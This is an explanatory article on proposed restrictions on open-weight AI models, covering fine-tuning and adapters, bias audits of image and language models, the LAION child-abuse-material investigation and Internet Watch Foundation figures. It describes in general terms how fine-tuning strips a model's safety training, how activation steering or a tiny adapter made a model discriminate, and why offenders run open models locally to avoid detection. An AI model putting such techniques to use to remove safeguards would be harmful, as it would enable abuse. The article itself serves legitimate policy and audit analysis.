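# Restrictions on open-weight AI models and the divisions they cause among AI ethics and AI safety advocates

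## What open-weight models are and what restricting them can mean

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that its developer has published in a form anyone can download, change and run. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama, the image generator Stable Diffusion and the R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Governments, companies and researchers have argued since at least 2023 about whether the law should restrict such releases. The debate also involves two communities that study the harms of AI. AI ethics advocates give priority to harms that AI already causes, such as bias, surveillance and sexual abuse imagery, while AI safety advocates give priority to mass-casualty misuse and the possibility that people lose control of AI. The two camps have a reputation for opposing each other, but members of each also seem to disagree among themselves about open weights.

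### Weights and who holds them

A language model or an image generator consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with the user's input to compute an output. During training, the developer's computers process an enormous body of text or pictures and repeatedly adjust each weight slightly until the outputs improve. The weights contain nearly everything the model has learned. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed. Someone who downloads the weights gets the result of that spending for free, though the largest models still need a lot of specialised hardware to run.

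With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Outsiders send requests through a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests), and the developer can filter or log those requests, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) places models on a gradient from closed to open. Google DeepMind's Flamingo, which nobody outside the company could use, was at the closed end. The next steps are models available only through an app, models with an API, models whose API also lets customers adapt them on the developer's machines, models with downloadable weights, and finally models released with their weights, training data and code. Bommasani and colleagues call a model open once its weights are widely available, and most participants in the policy debate draw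 the line in the same place.

"Open source" is a stricter standard, although journalists and companies often use the term for any downloadable model. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires that users be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. It also requires the developer to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Llama doesn't meet this definition because Meta withheld the training code and, in its Llama 2 licence, restricted use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users. James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI calls a weights-only release "open distribution" in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), because outsiders can run the model but can't see what went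 into it.

Even so, the weights alone give their holder four things that a customer of a closed service lacks.

- The holder can inspect the model. Some research on how a model arrives at its outputs needs direct access to the internal numbers, and an API doesn't supply them.
- The holder can retrain it on any material, without asking anyone.
- The holder can run it offline. A hospital can keep patient records on its own premises, and a village with no reliable internet connection can still use the model. For the same reason, nobody else sees what the holder does with it.
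- The holder can keep a fixed version. A closed model changes or disappears when its owner decides, or when a government does: in 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline under an export-control order, as Stanford HAI recounts. A copy on someone's own machine would have gone on working.

### Fine-tuning and adapters

The usual way to retrain a model is fine-tuning, a second and much shorter round of training. The user gives the finished model a small set of examples of the behaviour they want, and the same training procedure adjusts the weights to fit those examples. People fine-tune models for legal drafting, medical notes and languages that large companies neglect.

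Users can also fine-tune away the safeguards a developer built into a model to prevent harmful output. Training teaches the model to refuse certain requests, and this behavior is stored in the same weights, so further training can undo it. This can also happen by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training with changes that looked harmless and that standard evaluations often failed to flag.

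Fine-tuning with an adapter is cheaper still. The user leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers, which the program adds to them when it runs. In the most common design, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the user trains two thin grids of numbers and multiplies them together to get a correction for a whole block of the model. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers, the thin grids might be 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as the block. The finished file is small and easy to share. It needs the base model to work, but one base model can take any number of adapters, such as one for a style of watercolour and another for a particular person's face.

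### Why nobody can recall a release

A developer can open a closed model later but can't close it again once it is open. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as one of the defining features of managing the risk. Once the model file is public, people copy it to their own disks and to other sites, and no one can remotely disable those copies. A hosting platform (a site such as Hugging Face or Civitai, where people download models and modified versions of them) can delete its own copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is a significant barrier for casual users but a much weaker one for motivated users, who look for a copy elsewhere.

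Flaws are also harder to fix in open models. The owner of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user, while the publisher of an open one can only release a corrected version and hope that people adopt it. Licence terms don't help much either. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited it.

Users get past the safeguards on closed models too, and thieves could in principle steal closed weights, although according to the international assessment no confirmed public case was known as of December 2025. But the owner of a closed model can still withdraw it if it is misused, which is no longer possible once a model's weights have been openly released.

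### The two groups of advocates

The ethics camp consists of researchers and advocates who focus on present harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace its roots to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. The camp emphasises fairness, accountability and transparency. When a hiring system marks down women, its members ask which institution built the system, whose records it was built from, and who is accountable for the result, as well as checking the code for mistakes. They tend to favour regulation and giving the people affected a say.

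Catastrophic-risk researchers, the safety camp, build on the work of philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI far more capable than people might be impossible to control. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where effort does the most good, shaped the camp's priorities. Much of its work is technical and aims to make a system pursue the goals its makers intended, contain it if it doesn't, and understand its internal workings. The camp's more immediate worry is that a malicious person will use a capable model to build a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems.

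The two groups are usually described as rivals. Researchers who focus on present harms accuse the other group of spending money and attention on speculative disasters while real people are already being hurt. The other group complains that calls for "justice" are too vague for an engineer to act on. This rivalry leads to a prediction about open weights, which the legal scholar Nita Farahany relays from Ho, a sceptic of early restrictions: people who worry about bias will favour openness, so that researchers can audit the weights, and people who worry about catastrophe will favour closure.

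There is evidence of distance between the groups, but little of open hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and used a language model to score how each paper dealt with the other field. They found that 95.4% did not engage with it substantively, and only 32 papers set out to discredit it. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. That figure probably overstates the division somewhat, because they sorted papers by keyword, and 51% of authors with at least two papers had work that used both fields' vocabularies.

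Open-weight policy may divide present-harm researchers and catastrophic-risk researchers among themselves, rather than set one group against the other. A present-harm researcher who wants to audit models for racial bias has reason to want the weights published, while a colleague who works with victims of sexual deepfakes has reason to want some of them taken down. One catastrophic-risk researcher may be alarmed that the weights of a weapons-capable model cannot be recalled after release, while this may matter less to another who needs open models to study how to make AI safe. Whether the groups do divide this way has to be tested against what their members have supported, which depends a good deal on the restriction they were considering.

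### Six kinds of restriction

The broadest restriction is a ban on publishing weights, either for all models or for a class of them. In *Policy Approaches*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, lists a ban among the government's options but notes that developers in other countries could go on publishing weights, and that some lawyers argue the US Constitution protects their publication as speech. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, opposes a ban but notes that some safety experts expect one soon.

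Under a licensing requirement, a developer can publish a model's weights only after an agency approves its application. NTIA describes variants in which the agency could license the firms that receive the weights, or review the terms of release in advance. A related scheme, staged release, widens access in steps while the developer monitors for problems.

Mandatory pre-release testing requires developers to check a model for dangerous capabilities before publishing it. The requirement applies only above some threshold of capability, for which lawmakers often substitute the amount of computation used in training, as the European Union's AI Act does. NTIA recommended that the federal government set criteria for which models need such tests, and that the results be public as far as possible. A commentary in Tech Policy Press calls for outlawing open models that fail, which would make a testing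 rule work much like a licence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies wanting a ban on open weights but supports mandatory tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed, according to the essay *Responsibility follows control*.

Some restrictions depend on where a model was developed rather than on what it can do. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, has argued against proposals to bar Americans from using open models developed in China. Export controls instead restrict what a country's own developers may send abroad.

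Duties on hosting platforms move the obligation from the people who make models to the sites that distribute them. A platform might have to check uploads, act on complaints, or remove versions modified for harmful purposes. The Partnership on AI, which publishes guidance on releasing models, says policymakers often overlook hosting services and the people who adapt models. The Tech Policy Press commentary argues that most people who want a forbidden model would have to get it from a platform or run it on a rented cloud server, and that US law can reach both.

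The narrowest restriction criminalises making, possessing or distributing a model built to produce abuse imagery. That term covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), used here to mean sexual pictures or video of real people made with AI without their consent. Such an offence applies because of a model's purpose and does not restrict open-weight models in general.

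### Three models under the six restrictions

Suppose a European university publishes a language model with 3 billion weights for a minority language, and a European start-up publishes a model with 8 billion weights that turns written descriptions into photorealistic video. A third model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is real and has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Suppose also that the ban and the licence cover every model, that the testing threshold is based on training computation, and that the country limit is an American rule against Chinese models.

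| Restriction | University's language model | Video model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing weights | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Licence before release | Caught, approval likely | Caught, approval uncertain | Caught, approval uncertain |
| Mandatory testing above a threshold | Not caught | Not caught | Caught |
| Limits by country of origin | Not caught | Not caught | Caught |
| Duties on hosting platforms | Barely affected | Abusive versions caught | Dangerous versions caught, if the duty extends to them |
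| Offence for abuse-imagery models | Not caught | Abusive versions caught | Not caught |

In the testing row, the video model falls below the threshold, even though it is the likeliest of the three to be a source of abuse imagery. NTIA made the same point about a US category that began at 10 billion weights, noting that the models people use for NCII and CSAM are well below that size. Its example was Stable Diffusion 3, a family of models with 800 million to 8 billion weights. Bommasani and colleagues had already called licensing of computation-heavy models a mismatch for these harms, for the same reason. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because a size limit low enough to cover the smallest Stable Diffusion 3 model would also cover the university. A threshold based on whether a model can depict real people convincingly would work better, but most proposals for frontier models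 envision a different test.

The country rule is also odd because a company's move can change whether the rule covers its model, even if the weights stay the same. The rule would cover the start-up's video model if the start-up moved to Shenzhen, and it would no longer cover Kimi K3 if Moonshot AI moved to California.

The criminal offence applies to whoever trains an adapter on pictures of a classmate, or on abuse material, and uploads it, not to the start-up. That spares the university and most ordinary developers, but the base model, which the adapter needs to work, stays in circulation. The offence does not address the risk of an engineered pandemic, but someone whose chief concern is deepfake abuse could reasonably want the last two restrictions and none of the first four.

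The country rule matters more than it would have two years ago because the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, though they remain some months behind the best closed models. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, published in October 2026, Franzen (2026) expected Kimi K3.1 Pro, the 3-trillion-weight successor to Kimi K3, to take the lead among open models once Moonshot released the weights in November. On 3 December, Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it was 93 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 177 days for Ergo, an American alternative from Amazon. A ban that applied only to American developers would therefore not cover the most capable open models, unless it also applied to the American platforms and cloud companies that carry them.

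## The present-harm case for openness: auditing models for bias and abuse

Researchers who study present harms have reason to oppose restrictions on open weights because they want to check, without asking the developer's permission, what AI systems do to people. A company that sells a hiring tool has little incentive to search hard for discrimination in it, and even less to publish what it finds. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, note that most academic work on evaluating AI has historically used models whose weights, data and methods were open. If developers stop publishing these, regulators, journalists and rejected job applicants will depend much more on what companies choose to disclose.

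### What an auditor can do with queries, weights and data

Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical literature and sorted auditors' access into levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities from which a language model picks its next word. White-box access covers the whole model, so the auditor can read its weights, see the intermediate numbers (activations) it computes on the way to an answer, and fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An open-weight release gives everyone white-box access but often very little outside-the-box access.

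Auditors have examined the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 using queries, its weights and the kind of data it was trained on. An audit might test whether the model shows too few women when users ask for pictures of people at work.

An auditor with query access to a model can count what appears in its outputs. For *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenAI's closed DALL·E 2 for a "photo portrait" of someone in each of 146 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They repeated each request 210 times per model, which produced about 92,000 images. The people pictured don't exist, so they have no recorded gender, and the researchers didn't want to assign one by eye. Instead, they generated 2,040 reference images from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, used another model to convert each image into a list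 of numbers, and grouped similar images into 24 clusters. Then they matched every occupation picture to a cluster. A picture counted towards the women's share if "woman" was one of the two most common gender terms in the prompts behind its cluster.

| US occupations, by share of women | Women in the workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
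| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

The closed system did worst, and the researchers found that out without its weights, which is awkward for anyone who thinks queries are useless. But they couldn't be sure what they had measured. OpenAI had announced in July 2022 that it was using a new technique to make the people in its images more diverse, and many outsiders suspected that the service was quietly adding words to users' prompts. Luccioni and colleagues could neither rule this out nor confirm that they were querying the same model from one day to the next. They had no such doubts about Stable Diffusion. (Three of the four authors worked for Hugging Face, which benefits from the popularity of open models. They did publish their code.)

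With the weights, an auditor can look for where the skew arises. In Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, which guide the model as it removes random noise step by step until an image is left. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared neutral, feminine and masculine versions of the same prompts at the prompt, denoising and image stages. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1, the disparity was already present in the text encoder's output and carried through to the image. A developer who wants to fix the problem therefore knows to start with the encoder. Someone who runs the model can also change the settings that control how it removes noise, as *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) did to test whether they affect the gender balance of the lawyers in its images.

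With access to the training data, an auditor can investigate where the encoder and the rest of the model learned the association. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) studied a public dataset of some 400 million captioned images from the web. They used software to find the people in these images and labelled nearly 200 million of them by perceived gender and ethnicity. For each of more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor" or "client", they calculated what share of the images with that word in the caption showed women. They then generated images of the same roles with Stable Diffusion and compared the two shares. A linear fit accounted for 64% of the variation in gender bias across roles in version 1.1 and 63% in version 1.4.

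So most of the skew seems to come from how often particular words and faces appear together on the web. The evidence is a correlation, though, and LAION-400M was a stand-in for LAION-5B, the larger collection from which Stable Diffusion's developers drew their training images. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired these words with people who weren't white.

### Version changes, terms of use and cost

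A closed service can change between audits. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models as résumé screeners, with more than 24,000 paired job postings per model. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, a 2024 model favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and a 2026 model showed no gap. This audit also needed only queries. But once a company retires a version, nobody outside the company can repeat the test on it, including an applicant who wants to show that the old version treated them unfairly.

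The gender bias in OpenAI's image generators has also reversed between versions. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), DALL·E 2 heavily overrepresented men, whereas DALL·E 3 produced more women than men for 28 of 30 professions, and 73% of its pictures of "a pilot" showed women. An outsider can't tell from the pictures whether OpenAI retrained the model or rewrote the prompts.

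The same comparison found that two open models, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade, still favoured men. *BiasIG* (2026), however, tested both among eight image models and found them fairly balanced by sex but much weaker on racial diversity. The two audits may have used different prompts or measures. Anyone can investigate the disagreement by downloading both models and running both tests on them.

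Auditors of closed services also face a risk from the terms of use, because they need an account and the provider sets its conditions. Someone checking whether a service will produce racist abuse or sexual images of real people has to send requests that its filters are meant to block. If the terms forbid attempts to get past the filters, the auditor has broken them and may lose the account halfway through the study. Licences for open weights can contain prohibitions too, but the publisher can't cut off access to a copy the auditor has already downloaded.

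Open-weight models can also be cheap to test. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) used consumer hardware to audit six models with 3 billion to 8 billion weights. The largest open models don't offer the same saving. Few university groups could run Kimi K3 themselves, and an API may well be a cheaper way for them to test it.

### Audits of 2025 and 2026

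Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work for the Japanese company Recruit, tested whether the wording of a job advertisement changes how a model treats candidates. They told each model to act as a recruiter and rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly it would recommend a job to a candidate. The candidates had identical qualifications and differed only in stated gender or race. Advertisements full of words like "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's scores. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who weren't white, and this effect was considerably larger. They set the models to give the same answer every time, so another team should be able to reproduce the scores almost exactly. They could have put most of their questions to a closed service, but they would have lost control over the model version. The test would then have lost much of its value, because employers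 are supposed to repeat it before they publish an advertisement.

The main experiment in Tripathy and Buckmann's *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) would have been impossible on a closed service. They gave 1,500 pairs of made-up mortgage applications to Google's open-weight model Gemma 3. The applications in each pair were identical except that one applicant had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. The model approved both groups at the same rate, so an auditor who could only query it would probably have passed it.

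The researchers then looked at the activations. At each layer of the model, they subtracted the internal state for the white-sounding name from the state for the Black-sounding name and averaged the result over all pairs. This average difference grew from layer to layer, so the internal state contained information about race that didn't appear to affect the model's decisions. To find out whether it could, they added a multiple of the average difference to the internal state while the model was running, or subtracted it to push in the opposite direction. At some of the middle layers, this reversed nearly all the decisions. In Gemma 3, pushing white applicants towards the Black average had far more effect than pushing Black applicants towards the white average. In the Chinese model Qwen 2.5, pushing Black applicants towards the white average had more effect.

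The multiplier α ranged from 5 to 40, so the researchers were injecting a signal many times stronger than an applicant's name produces by itself. A model that behaves fairly on real applications is arguably fair, even if such an intervention can make it discriminate. But the researchers also brought out the bias in less artificial ways. They had another language model rewrite the instructions repeatedly, and it found wording that disadvantaged Black applicants without openly asking for discrimination. Fine-tuning an adapter of fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer made the model consistently biased, which would matter to a bank that adapts an open model to its own business.

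Internal access may also help with repairs. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave closed and open models hiring tasks with realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture. Both kinds of model showed gaps in interview rates of up to 12%, and instructions not to discriminate, which had worked in simpler tests, no longer did. Neutralising the directions in the activations that corresponded to race and gender did work, but a customer of a closed service would have to ask the owner to do this. The method isn't always so effective. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) removed a gender direction from models that make recommendations, and the gender difference shrank much less in their outputs than in their activations. An auditor who measures bias only in the activations can therefore badly misjudge the bias in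 the outputs.

Hospitals have begun to run open-weight models on their own machines, which gives these audits a practical use. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a radiology pilot in which 22 doctors used such a model, and lists several recent audits of open-weight models. One audit compared how urgently ten models rated sick children when a single detail about the patient changed. Another tested a local copy of Mistral 7B on 4,659 altered medical exam questions. A hospital could run tests like these on the same copy its doctors use, with real patient records.

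### What outsiders found in the LAION datasets

The best-known discoveries of this kind came from training data. LAION, a German non-profit, built its datasets of web links and captions because OpenAI had kept its own collection of captioned images private. Soon after the first large LAION dataset appeared in 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (*Multimodal datasets*, 2021) typed ordinary words into its search page and got pornography, including images of rape, even for innocent terms such as "aunty". They then searched all 414 million captions. Of the 34,516 entries that contained "Desi", a word for South Asian people and things, 34% also had a term from a short list of sexual words in the caption or link. The share was 28% for "Latina" and 16% for "nun". The list included "hot" and "adult", so it must have caught some harmless entries. Still, LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the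 whole dataset was unsafe, and its automatic filter had rated most of the suspect "Desi" entries as unlikely to be unsafe.

Two years later Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, tested the popular belief that enlarging a dataset dilutes its faults. They ran hate speech detection software on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from its successor, which has 2 billion English captions. The share of hateful, targeted or aggressive captions rose from 0.298% in LAION-400M to 0.344% in its successor. The increase was about 12% even when measured from the top of the first estimate's margin of error to the bottom of the second's. These shares are small, and they rest on one detection tool that nobody had tested on different varieties of English, but 0.344% of the larger dataset is around 8 million captions. The team took samples because it lacked the resources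 to process everything. Downloading the larger dataset alone would have needed 6.2 terabytes of storage.

The most serious finding began when a researcher noticed captions suggesting that a public dataset contained child sexual abuse material, according to Fortune (2023). The researcher couldn't get anyone to act and went to David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory. Thiel described what followed to Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

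The dataset was LAION-5B, which has almost 6 billion entries. Looking for such images is itself a crime in most circumstances, so Thiel had to search without seeing or storing any. Thiel's team submitted web links to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service, which fetched each picture, reduced it to a kind of fingerprint and compared it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. The links from the original tip produced no matches. The team then checked the entries that LAION's own filter had rated most likely to be explicit, and found matches. It sent the matching links to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such material, and they removed the false matches.

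PhotoDNA was slow, at about five queries a second, so the team needed to narrow the search. LAION's dataset included a numerical description of what each image showed. The team looked for entries with descriptions similar to those of the confirmed cases, which yielded hundreds of thousands of new candidates to scan. To find previously unknown abuse images, it ran those that PhotoDNA didn't match through a classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, and sent the most likely cases to the Canadian centre. Finally, it compared exact file fingerprints in the dataset with a list held by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

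Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported many hundreds of known abuse images, as well as new ones verified by outside parties. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* gives totals of more than 3,000 suspected images and about 1,000 confirmed ones. The true number was certainly higher, since some 30% of the links were already dead; Thiel guessed it was two to five times what the team had found. LAION took the dataset down at once. Cleaning it was hard because a public record of the deleted links would have served as a directory of abuse images. A version with several thousand of the links removed went online the following year.

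Thiel told Hendrix that the investigation was possible only because the developers had been open about their training material. He suspected that closed models had the same problem to varying degrees, but nobody outside the companies could check.

But early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open model, were also trained on a broad slice of the dataset that included both explicit images and images of children. Thiel thought this combination enabled them to produce CSAM. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that Stability AI, the company behind the model, said it had filtered the data before training. Thiel thought the models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 had done clearly more harm than good. But he disagreed with colleagues who wanted no open models at all, and argued that closed developers' datasets should be open to audit too.

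### Open weights without open data

Thiel's search and the two audits of LAION's captions didn't use Stable Diffusion's weights. All three would have been possible if Stability AI had kept the weights secret, as long as LAION still published the links. Most developers of open-weight models now publish the weights but withhold the training data, so outsiders can't audit that data in the same way. James Landay told Stanford HAI that without the data, researchers can't study how it shapes a model's cultural assumptions or check how fairly it represents different populations. He wants releases to meet the top tier of the Linux Foundation's openness framework, which requires the code and either the training data or a thorough, auditable account of it.

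Tripathy and Buckmann learned a good deal about the inside of Gemma 3 from its weights, although they couldn't trace the racial signal to particular features of the model and had no way to trace it to particular documents. Landay therefore goes too far when he adds that without the data researchers can only watch a finished system from the outside and guess.

Events since 2023 have not encouraged developers to disclose their training data. LAION faced a scandal after publishing its links, while companies that had scraped the same web in private did not. Thiel observed that newer versions of Stable Diffusion were safer but that their developers disclosed less about the training. As long as disclosure is voluntary, the most candid developers will attract the most trouble. A law requiring all developers to document their training data, or to let inspectors examine it, would help auditors of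 that data more than a right to publish weights would.

### Auditing the product

AI affects people through products, which contain more than a model. A company that builds a hiring tool on Llama may fine-tune it, give it hidden instructions and filter its answers. An audit of the weights Meta published could miss bias that any of these steps introduced. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes this case for black-box testing. Querying the deployed system produces evidence about that system, works regardless of its components, and carries less risk than stronger forms of access. On this view, query access is the minimum for any informative audit, and a regulator should have to justify asking for more.

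The evidence from image models partly supports this. Luccioni and colleagues also tested 11 popular models from Hugging Face, all built on Stable Diffusion, and found that the diversity of their output varied with how people had adapted them. Users of those versions would have learned little from a clean result for the base model. But the researchers could make the comparison only because the adapted versions were public too. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor restricted to queries can't separate a model from its filters, so a filter may hide a fault that returns when the company changes the filter. Querying a product is the better way to find out whether it discriminates today, while weights are more useful for finding out why it does and whether a repair will last.

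### Supervised access for vetted researchers

Auditors could have access to weights and data without the public having it. Casper and colleagues want serious audits to include the weights and the development records. Advocates of openness could easily cite them, but they don't argue that developers should publish their weights. Their paper appeared at the main conference on fairness and accountability, and several of its authors, including Max Tegmark and David Krueger, are known for their work on catastrophic risk. It describes how to give auditors access without leaks. A company could run an auditor's code on the real model and return only the results. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model first, or work at the company's offices under guard, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Confidentiality duties and rules on conflicts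 of interest could follow those for financial auditors.

Such a scheme could have accommodated the mortgage experiment. It might suit a search like Thiel's better than open data does, since that search depended throughout on organisations with special legal permission. Getting companies to agree is difficult, however. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law compels them. They note that Google, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, argued that there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to its source code. When they wrote, researchers also had not solved the technical problem of building an interface that is flexible enough for real research and still keeps the weights safe.

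Someone also has to decide who counts as a vetted researcher. Vinay Prabhu, who co-wrote both LAION audits, listed himself as an independent researcher, as did Adam Karvonen in the hiring study. The person who tipped off Thiel had a suspicion but no proof, and had failed to get anyone to act. A committee that grants access to established institutions with a research plan would probably have admitted Thiel, but it might never have heard from that person. This is the best argument for access without permission, and it applies to data at least as much as to weights.

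Thiel recommended that, where feasible, platforms stop distributing versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. But he also told Hendrix that some researchers still needed to study the model and how the abuse material had affected its training, and that someone would have to work out how they could do so safely.

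## The present-harm case for restriction: nonconsensual imagery and child abuse material

Thiel's advice to stop distributing unsafe versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 came from work on child protection. Open weights look much less attractive in that field than they do to someone auditing a hiring tool. Child-protection bodies, survivors' advocates and researchers who study nonconsensual intimate imagery also give priority to present harms. Many of them regard open image and video models as the main source of AI-made abuse imagery and want limits on how companies build and distribute such models. Most don't ask for a ban on open weights.

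In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) count creating an intimate image without consent as abuse, even if nobody ever posts it, along with sharing such an image and threatening to create or share one. They add that activists reject the phrase "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" suggests that the person in the picture agreed to it. This definition of abuse makes open weights a bigger problem than a narrower one would, because a website can remove a posted image, but nobody is in a position to notice when someone makes one on a home computer.

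### From developer to distributor

Several kinds of actor usually contribute to an abusive image. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces the chain for video. A developer trains a general-purpose model and publishes the weights, which a hosting platform distributes. A modifier downloads the model, fine-tunes it to produce sexual content or imitate a particular person, and uploads the result, which others may modify again. An app maker puts a modified model behind a simple web page, so a customer only has to supply a photograph. A user with some technical skill can skip the app and run the modified model at home. Distributors, such as social networks, messaging groups and dedicated websites, then spread the images.

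Kamachee and colleagues regard developers and hosting platforms as the bottlenecks because there are few of them and many modifiers and users. Ding and colleagues map a wider set of 11 kinds of technology, including search engines, app stores, advertising networks and payment processors, and explain why action at a single point often fails. When Reddit banned a face-swapping forum with more than 90,000 subscribers in 2018, many members moved to a dedicated site that offered technical help as well as videos. After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users archived more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them again to Hugging Face, according to Kamachee and colleagues.

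### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The best-known figures on child abuse material come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity whose analysts may legally search for and view such material. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. The charity's annual data page, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, gives a combined total of 15,036 for 2024 and 2025, so the 2024 figure must have been about 7,007 and the increase between 14% and 15%.

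Within that modest increase, the material shifted sharply toward video. The analysts found 3,443 AI videos in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. Subtracting the videos from the totals leaves 4,586 still images in 2025, down about a third from 6,994. The IWF's analysts think that people who used to make stills may have moved to video when several open video models came out in 2025. The charity doesn't record which model produced an image, so this is only their impression.

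The analysts also placed 65% of the AI videos in Category A, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. Category A is the most serious of three categories in British sentencing guidelines and covers penetrative and sadistic abuse. The IWF concludes that offenders use AI to make more violent material than they could otherwise obtain. That seems likely, although the gap could be partly explained if the analysts found the AI videos in different places, such as forums for committed offenders. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI images for which the analysts recorded the child's sex.

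These numbers don't measure how much abuse material exists. The IWF warns that its counts depend on where its analysts look and on what the public reports. The 8,029 items came from only 491 reports, an average of 16 each, so a few large finds could change the total considerably. The counts may also be too low, because analysts record an item as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates this, and they can't see what people keep on their own disks or exchange over encrypted networks. AI material is still a small part of all the abuse material the IWF's analysts handle.

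Stills increased again in 2026. The IWF announced in October that it had found more AI images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports 6,310 for the half-year and 4,512 for 2025, though the 2025 figure is slightly lower than the charity's earlier totals imply. Compared with 2024, the increase looks steeper than the annual totals had suggested, because the IWF found nearly as many stills in six months as in that entire year.

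American figures are far larger but harder to interpret. Kamachee and colleagues report that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite more than 440,000 for the first half of 2025. These figures count reports, not images, and include other forms of exploitation, such as guides to grooming. They don't show what share involved an open model.

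### Why offenders prefer open models

IWF analysts who read offenders' messages on dark web forums found that open models remained the tool of choice there. The models run on the offender's own machine, can be used for any request, and send nothing to a company that might filter or report it. Some forums ban members who try to use cloud services for this purpose, for fear that company records could identify offenders. Running a model locally helps these users avoid detection, just as it lets a hospital keep patient records on its own premises.

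Offenders also value the ability to modify models. On one forum in December 2025, analysts counted 202 models on offer, some of which imitated identified abuse victims, child actors or young athletes. The most popular discussions about sharing models had tens of thousands of views.

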